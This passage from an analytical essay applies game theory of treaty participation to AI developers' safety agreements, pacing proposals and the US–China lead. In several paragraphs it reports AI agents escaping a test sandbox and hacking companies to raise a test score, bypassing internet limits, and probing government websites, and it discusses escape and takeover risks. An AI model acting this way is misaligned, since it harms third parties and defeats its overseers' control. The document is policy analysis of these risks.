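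Agreements on plant diseases may be a real example. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compared a worldwide convention, which then had 81 signatories, with an agreement among 22 countries in South-East Asia and the Pacific. The worldwide convention required countries to do little more than set up plant protection organizations to issue health certificates and regulate imports. The regional agreement had a committee that could recommend import bans and quarantines by majority vote. But its members promised only their "best endeavours" to apply them, and a European agreement with 31 signatories was also fairly weak. The regional agreement may also have been stronger because neighbours have more to fear from each other's pests, rather than because it had fewer members.

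### When modest terms do better

Weak terms can have an advantage that this comparison leaves out, which is that more parties will stay. In the original restraint game, members always provide the amount that is best for their group, and only three remain. Suppose they instead agree to provide 65 per cent of that amount. With five members, each provides 3.25 units and gets

5 × 3.25 − 3.25² ÷ 2 = 10.97

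If one leaves, the remaining four provide 65 per cent of 4 units, or 2.6 each. The leaver provides 1 unit and gets

4 × 2.6 + 1 − 1² ÷ 2 = 10.90

It is slightly better off staying, so all five do. The same calculation gives the results for other terms.

| Terms, as a share of what is best for the members | Members that stay | Restraint by each member | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
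| 100% | 3 | 3 units | 45% |
| 79% | 4 | 3.2 units | 63% |
| 65% | 5 | 3.25 units | 81% |

The modest agreement achieves much more of the possible gain than the ambitious one, and it requires slightly more of each member. Its terms are modest only compared with what five players could ideally do. In this example, the members do not have to choose between depth and breadth.

Finus and Maus similarly concluded in *Modesty may pay!* that modest targets can raise participation in an environmental treaty enough to make it more successful, although such a treaty cannot achieve the full gain from cooperation. Barrett also argued in *Consensus Treaties* (2002) that countries may prefer a weaker treaty that everyone joins.

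The margin in the five-player game is thin, however. At 66 per cent instead of 65, a member would gain by leaving. The result also requires the other four to reduce their restraint when a member leaves. If they kept providing 3.25 units each, the leaver would get 13.5.

Members might also find it hard to keep the terms modest. Once all five have joined, they will be tempted to raise their restraint to the ideal level, which would give each of them 12.5. One of them would then gain by leaving, and the group would begin to shrink. Modest terms therefore work only if the members can commit to keeping them.

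Modest agreements also achieve less in larger groups. Ten players will all stay if they provide about 35 per cent of the ideal amount, which secures 48 per cent of the possible gain. A hundred players will all stay only if they provide less than 4 per cent of the ideal amount, which secures about 5 per cent of the possible gain. That is still far more than the 0.1 per cent that three ambitious members would secure.

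The calculation also depends on the players being alike. Identical players all gain from the wider membership and need mild terms because each is tempted to free-ride, but the reluctant player in the earlier example needed them because it had little interest in the goal. Asking less of that player alone, or paying it, would be better than weakening everyone's obligations.

### What universality adds

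These payoffs leave out some benefits of full membership, such as legitimacy. A rule that nearly every state has accepted is harder to dismiss as a device of the powerful, particularly if smaller states helped to write it. Bjertén reports in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* (2025) that many governments at a September 2025 conference stressed the test ban's near-universal support, with 187 signatures. This support may have made testing politically harder even for India and Pakistan, which have not tested since 1998. But the treaty gained it without taking effect, so legitimacy is a reason to invite every state but not necessarily to wait for all of them to join.

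Full membership also removes havens where people can carry on an activity that members have restricted. A country with no fishing fleet may look harmless until foreign owners register their boats there to escape a quota. An outsider's present share of the activity does not reflect this danger. A ban on trade with outsiders, like the Montreal Protocol's, can partly prevent the problem, but it is less useful where outsiders do not need to sell anything to members.

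A further argument is that an absent rival gives members an excuse to leave. When Russia dropped its legal commitment to the test ban by revoking its ratification, it said that it was matching the American position. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, called the decision "a significant step in the wrong direction", according to Arab News' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but the United States had never ratified the treaty either. Russia also said it would not test unless the United States did, and it has not so far resumed confirmed testing.

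### When to insist

The choice between a smaller agreement and a universal one often depends on how much of the smaller group's cuts outsiders would undo. Suppose countries responsible for 70 per cent of an activity are willing to halve their activity, while a universal agreement could get only a 30 per cent cut from everyone. The smaller group would reduce the total by 35 per cent if outsiders did not respond, and it would achieve more than the universal agreement as long as outsiders undid less than a seventh of its cuts.

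Insisting on everyone makes sense when the activity can easily move to non-members or when a single absentee can spoil the result, as with smallpox eradication. It also makes sense when the parties are few and similar and milder terms would keep them all in. Critics of the requirement are right when most of the benefit comes from parties already willing to act and the holdouts would merely fail to contribute. Waiting for the holdouts then wastes time and lets them demand more.

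Neither approach helps much when the party that refuses is the one whose conduct matters most. Lowering the threshold lets the others start without that party, but the agreement may then not reach its goal. Weakening the terms may persuade it to join, but the goal may have to change.

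## What AI developers have agreed to, and who stayed out

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, have joined several safety agreements since 2023. Some of their leaders now also call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models advance, without necessarily stopping. None of the agreements so far sets such limits. They are therefore a weak test of whether outsiders matter, because a company gains little by staying out of an agreement that requires little of its members.

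### Four agreements

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and every leading American developer of the time. A few more joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three other leading Chinese developers, did not sign.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the severe risks the company's models might pose, the point at which those risks would become intolerable, and how the company would keep them below that point. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that point, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

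On paper, no later agreement has gone further than this. A signatory that reached its limit was supposed to stop even if its rivals carried on. But each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether it had reached that limit, and the agreement had no penalty for breaking the promise. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had published only a draft.

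Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement. xAI had not joined by August 2026. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists three conditions for membership: the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. A company may therefore be absent because it decided not to join or because the members don't think it qualifies.

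Members of the Frontier Model Forum fund safety research, and in March 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Restraint also benefits companies that don't take part, but sharing information mainly benefits members. They can withhold warnings from a company that shares nothing, so it can't benefit without contributing, and they can start with whichever companies are willing.

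The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and give regulators a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

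Meta gained less from this refusal than the holdouts in earlier sections did from theirs. The code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which applies to every company that offers such models in the EU. Meta still has to meet the same legal duties and show its compliance another way. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how an agreement fares when outsiders are free to do as they like.

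The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own models and sell other developers' models through their cloud services, did not sign. Neither did Mistral or any Chinese company.

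Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of checks that the signatories accepted:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

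The Accord is voluntary. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and tests, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different audits.

The signatories met Trump's AI task force on 3 December and set deadlines (CNA, 2026). By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet.

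| Developer | Seoul commitments (2024) | Frontier Model Forum (by August 2026) | EU code (at its launch in 2025) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
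| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to all four. All three were missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 to build and share open-source security tools. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, lists Microsoft and SpaceX among its founders. Anyone can use open-source tools, so companies outside the alliance give up very little.

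### What membership costs

These gaps have done no visible damage, probably because members have to do so little. A company that hires an auditor can keep training its next model as fast as before. Many developers already had internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring, so for them part of the Accord only describes what they already did. In the restraint game from earlier sections, this is like five players agreeing to provide the 1 unit that each would have provided alone. A sixth player who refused to join would have no extra restraint to take advantage of.

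The list of signatories also suggests that signing required little sacrifice. Earlier in September, Huang had argued that AI companies were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. He could sign without changing his mind, since nothing in the Accord requires anyone to slow down. Zuckerberg also welcomed the Accord, calling it significant that "every major American lab" had committed to these controls, in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

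The Accord could become more burdensome, because signatories also promised to fix whatever problems the checks reveal. If an auditor's findings led one company to hold back a model for three months, its competitors would gain three months on it, and a company with no auditor would never face such a delay. The absence of some developers would matter much only if audits caused delays like this.

### Calls to slow down together

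In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

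The same month, employees of AI companies, including OpenAI researchers, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted a joint slowdown to be possible, but did not go as far as asking their employers to begin one.

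The government had already slowed some companies. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But these measures applied to particular models and did not set a pace for the industry.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a three-step plan. He gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was beginning to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He argued that companies could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and spent it on safety.

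His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, regardless of what other companies did. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He thought this would need government support, partly because competition law might forbid such an agreement. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China.

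The first step matters to the others because a company that will slow down only if its rivals do must be able to check on them. An evaluator working inside a rival's offices could tell whether a training run has stopped. The Accord's signatories promised an outside auditor but did not specify this kind of access.

Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The more an agreement would slow its members down, the harder he expects it to be to reach.

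The heads of several rivals replied within two days, and The Indian Express collected their answers in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman agreed that pacing was needed, promised evaluators the same access, and said companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction and repeated his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology.

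Zuckerberg was less willing, implying in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together and noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company that delays models when it sees a problem may not need a treaty to do so, but his position leaves each company to decide how long it can wait while the others continue.

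David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the companies were free to stop at any time and accused them of demanding regulation as a condition of stopping. Any single company can stop, but Sacks overlooked the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that stops alone still faces the risks its rivals create. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Cohere would probably be outside the arrangement, and Gomez objected that members might use the rules against companies like his.

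Seventeen days after the essay, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI and Google signed the Accord. It included outside audits, the part of the plan that each company could carry out alone, but no limit on the pace of development.

### Promises that depend on the others

Anthropic's promises show how rivals affect what a company is willing to do. Its safety policy used to commit it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it weakened that pledge, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

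In June Anthropic described another condition. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

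That criticism is fair if one refusal is enough to release Anthropic. But the condition covers only developers near the frontier, a much shorter list than everyone who trains AI models, so it requires a sufficient group rather than universal participation. In the quoted sentence, however, Anthropic does not name the companies or say whether a single holdout among them would matter, and it writes only that it would "expect" to slow down.

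Companies that make conditional promises separately can also keep them without doing anything. Suppose three developers each promise to slow down if the other two do. If none of them slows down, none has broken its promise. A treaty with a minimum-participation clause solves this by binding everyone at the same moment. With separate promises, one developer has to go first or all three have to agree on a date.

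### Slowing down alone

OpenAI has paused training several times without waiting for other developers to do the same. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

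This pause was expensive, but OpenAI got much of the benefit. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, whatever its rivals do. A government that clears mines from its own farmland also benefits regardless of what others do. The pause shows that a developer will stop alone to repair its own systems, but it is much weaker evidence that one would stop alone to slow the whole field.

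Anthropic's latest delay is closer to that. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which he says that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

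Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with security by January.

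Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The same fact limits what a company can achieve alone. If the leader delays its next model, the world gets a model of that capability later by whichever is shorter, the leader's delay or its lead over the next developer:

postponement = the smaller of (leader's delay, leader's lead)

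A leader that is three months ahead and waits six weeks postpones the advance by six weeks. If it waits six months it postpones it by only three, because the second company gets there first. A delay by a company that is already behind postpones nothing. (The calculation assumes that rivals don't change their own pace in response.)

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a stock market filing of 26 October, and it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although they also joined a major stock index that day.

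Some of these doubts have partial answers. A false statement in a filing to investors carries legal risk, as the blog concedes, so the delay was probably real. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might be able to confirm the dates. The company may have made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

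Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day rule. For two weeks after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic imposes on itself alone is thus roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment that the company may extend, but the gap is the clearest sign so far of how much a developer's restraint depends on its rivals' participation.

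He hopes that acting first will also persuade rivals. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay ahead also gives the others a reason to race.

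So far rivals have copied the easier steps more readily. OpenAI promised within a day to match the embedded evaluators. It responded to the six-week delay within hours, but it made a proposal for the whole industry instead of matching the delay. Altman and Brockman wanted flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, which developers would raise as safety methods improved. They argued that without common rules a cautious company would lose out to competitors that ignored the risks. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so even willing companies would first have to agree on a common method.

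## How much an AI developer outside an agreement could undo

If the leading American developers agreed to pace their work, American officials would worry most about Chinese developers outside the agreement. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research on global problems. La Opinión's *El plan de Anthropic y OpenAI para desacelerar la IA puede beneficiar* (2026) describes the fear that the gap could disappear much sooner than expected if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. Even Amodei called this the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal, as Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* reports.

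ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued in December 2026 that the fear of outsiders taking the lead is exaggerated, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones and an American slowdown would slow them too. The dispute is about the offset rate, which is high if outsiders carry on and take the lead, and negative if they slow down with the members.

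### Dangers that need only one developer

How much an outsider matters also depends on the danger, because some harms require only that one careless developer reach a certain level of capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was good enough at hacking to alarm the White House, and in July 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* expected a Chinese developer to match it soon. Most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Criminals could use such a model regardless of what the American companies had agreed. This is the weakest-link rule from an earlier section, and the members' restraint helps only if it slows the outsider too.

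Other dangers come from the most capable system in the world, whoever owns it. Such a system might escape control in ways that weaker ones could not, or speed up the development of its successors. An outside developer several months behind the members adds little to these dangers, and undoes their restraint only by overtaking them.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose chips that can prove how their owners have used them. They think a few unregistered chips would probably not stop such a system from governing the most powerful models, but that most goals would still require some assurance that all the relevant actors were following the rules.

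### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when competing firms would hold back without any agreement to enforce. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with at the time, rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is below the firms' maximum speed.

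There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as the leading firm's capability rises further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

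The outcome turns on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it would be if both firms raced from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing | Each firm earns more when both race than when both pace |
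| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both firms do better by pacing together, but the best reply to a rival that always races is to race |
| Above 1 | Only pacing | A leader gains by waiting at the threshold for a while, even if its rival always races |

At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level on the threshold each get 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured against their initial profits. Now suppose that one firm starts slightly ahead and that its rival will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.345 if it races at once and 0.340 if it waits for the rival to draw level and then races. That small difference is enough to make the leader race at once.

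In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it at the threshold, because it expects the rival to stop there too. A leader already far above the threshold races on, since waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. An outsider that closes the gap therefore defeats the members' restraint only if it keeps racing once it has caught up.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. If the risk above the threshold is constant and g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would pace even when the dangers are much smaller.

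### When firms can hide their progress

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can therefore race unnoticed for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead equal to the lag multiplied by (1 − g), and it keeps that lead even if both firms race from then on.

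In the same example, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, or about 0.09 units at a constant hazard of 0.6. For scale, a firm that races while its rival stands still doubles its profit in about 0.35 units. The firms therefore have to watch each other more closely when the danger is milder. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough to sustain pacing at any lag.

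This is an argument for Amodei's plan to place evaluators inside each company, since they would shorten the lag. But a developer outside the agreement is unlikely to let them in, so members would learn about its progress only when it released a model.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it doesn't cover the case where two developers hold back and a third does not. *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), an early model of AI races, allowed for more competitors and found that adding them can increase the danger. Each team in that model chooses only once how much safety to give up for speed, so knowing more about rivals can also increase the danger, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn.

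The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits matters at least as much. A hacking spree by an outsider's agents might ruin companies in other countries but leave the outsider's own business intact, so the outsider would have less reason to stop at the threshold than either firm in the model. The model's follower also learns nothing from the leader, so the model leaves out the main point in dispute between Sacks and ChinaTalk.

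### How far behind the outsiders are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to La Opinión. 80,000 Hours puts this lag at six and a half months. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

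Some measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's annual report on AI found that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, but a difference in scores doesn't show how long it would take to catch up. Epoch may also understate the gap, because it dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk notes that American developers often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese ones tend to rush theirs out. Its author would add about two months to the American lead for this reason.

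ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The larger figure builds on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that gap alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

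The institute attributes most of the difference to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a more capable one). It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk thinks the whole benefit of following is somewhat larger and calls it "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. A developer that waits a few months can copy proven methods, buy training data for much less than the first customers paid, and benefit from leaks and theft.

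These estimates are plausible but weakly supported. Nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to learn from, and the distillation figure relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments DeepSeek reported. Estimates of the value of computing power also vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post, equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years.

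### Limiting inputs and delaying releases

The effect on the lead depends on how the members slow down. ChinaTalk considers limits on research inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. Each step up in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up half its computing power loses less ground than one might expect.

The Institute for Progress's figures give a rough estimate of the effect. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Halving American computing power would then cut the lead due to computing power alone from 13 months to just under 10. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months for Chinese developers, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about three. If distillation always recovers half the lead, about five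 months would remain.

American developers would lose their whole lead if they gave up three quarters of their computing power under the first calculation, or nearly all of it under the second. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would erase a large part of the lead but probably not all of it. A ban on using AI to automate research could be riskier for the members. If automation greatly speeds up research and the outsider keeps using it, the outsider might gain on them much faster than these figures suggest.

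ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets developers keep building but makes them test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose American developers delay each release by an extra six months. If Chinese progress depended entirely on American releases, it would slip by six months too. The best Chinese model on the market would still be about seven months behind the best American one, and further behind American companies' unreleased models. If Chinese progress didn't depend on American releases at all, the gap on the market would shrink from about seven months to about one.

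ChinaTalk expects something close to the first outcome. But it acknowledges that delaying releases does not pace development, because capabilities keep growing inside the companies. A delay gives everyone more time to prepare for misuse of the next model but does little about a system that escapes from its developer.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns from the leader. Each month it closes part of the gap through its own research, and a fixed fraction of whatever gap remains through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the follower gets closer. A follower that relied on diffusion then takes longer to catch up than its lag suggests:

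catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that learns almost nothing from the leader has a u close to zero and catches up in about the length of its lag. If u is 3.9, diffusion accounts for 80 per cent of the follower's progress and catching up takes twice as long, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

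Gan inferred the amount of diffusion rather than measuring it. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calculated that they imply a diffusion share of 81 per cent in a fuller version of the model. The calculation therefore shows what would have to be true for ChinaTalk's side to be right, but it isn't independent evidence that it is true.

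A leader that slows down instead of stopping stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's scenario, the leader could slow down a lot and still meet this condition, because the follower working alone would advance at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full pace from the same level. But if the leader slowed to just above that minimum, its lead would shrink almost to nothing, and it would have no time to respond if it had misjudged the follower.

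Gan also gives each country's systems their own risk of catastrophe, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model only the best system is dangerous. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause lowers it to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and to 27 per cent if both do. On these figures, the outsider undoes only 2 percentage points of the 53-point reduction from a joint pause.

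That result assumes that the danger ends when the first country builds AI better than human experts in every field, perhaps because it can then restrain the other. If the follower keeps going until it builds such a system too, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent when both race and 94 per cent when the leader pauses alone. The follower then defeats most of the purpose of the pause without taking the lead. The percentages rest on the forecasters' guesses about the danger, so the difference between the results under the two assumptions is more informative than any single number.

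### An offset rate for a pause

The net-effect formula from an earlier section can express both sides' assumptions. It combines the members' share of an activity, their cut and the offset rate. Suppose all the leading American developers stop improving their models for a fixed time, while one outsider is seven months behind. The members' share is 100 per cent, because they alone determine how good the world's best model is, and their cut is also 100 per cent.

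If the outsider keeps its speed, as the pessimists assume, it catches up after seven months. If it loses everything it gains from following, as in ChinaTalk's estimate, it takes about 13.5 months. If the outsider then improves the best model as fast as the members would have, the offset rate is the share of the pause remaining after it catches up.

| Length of the pause | Offset rate if the outsider keeps its speed | Offset rate if it loses the benefit of following |
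|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 42% | 0% |
| 24 months | 71% | 44% |
| 36 months | 81% | 63% |

A one-year pause would therefore delay further progress by seven months on the pessimists' view and by the full 12 months on ChinaTalk's. The two sides should agree that the outsider can't undo any of the delay from a pause of up to seven months. They differ most over a pause of slightly more than a year. Both should expect the outsider to undo a large part of the delay from a much longer pause.

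The true catch-up time probably lies between the two estimates, as Gan's 12 months does. An outsider could still learn from models the leaders had already released, so it wouldn't immediately lose all the benefit of following them. It would also take longer to catch up if the members slowed down rather than stopped. If they continued at half speed and the outsider kept its own speed, it would need 14 months instead of seven.

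The outsider doesn't have to work any harder to undo a pause in this way. Its progress starts to improve the world's best model only once it takes the lead. The table may overstate how fast it would progress after that, because it would no longer have a leader to follow and would have far less computing power than the members. In Gan's scenario, it would slow down sharply.

China may not want to lead in AI. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout industry and public services, and are not aiming for AI that matches humans at everything. But their goals could change if a pause put the lead within reach, and companies such as Zhipu have their own ambitions.

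The formula gives a different answer for dangers that a single developer can create. Suppose some future level of capability would make it easy for criminals to shut down power grids. An outsider that keeps its speed would reach that level on the same day whether or not the members pause. If the outsider depends on American work, the pause might delay the outsider by six or seven months. The agreement therefore delays this kind of danger only if the offset rate is negative, meaning that the outsider slows down when the members pause.

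### How long members have to respond

The problem would remain even if the outsider joined the agreement, because it could promise to pause and then advance in secret. Gan calls the time a country has to act on such an advance its response window. The leader's window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own research.

Computing power keeps growing during a pause even if everybody complies, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In Gan's scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

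Gan then asks how short the window can become before the countries in the example would stop paying for inspections.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheating government in time, it ends up in a race and gets a payoff of 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile if the chance of being caught within the window is at least 32 per cent, since at 32 per cent the expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5. That is a modest requirement, but meeting it does not make the pause secure against a government that miscalculates, because cheating could still succeed about two times in three.

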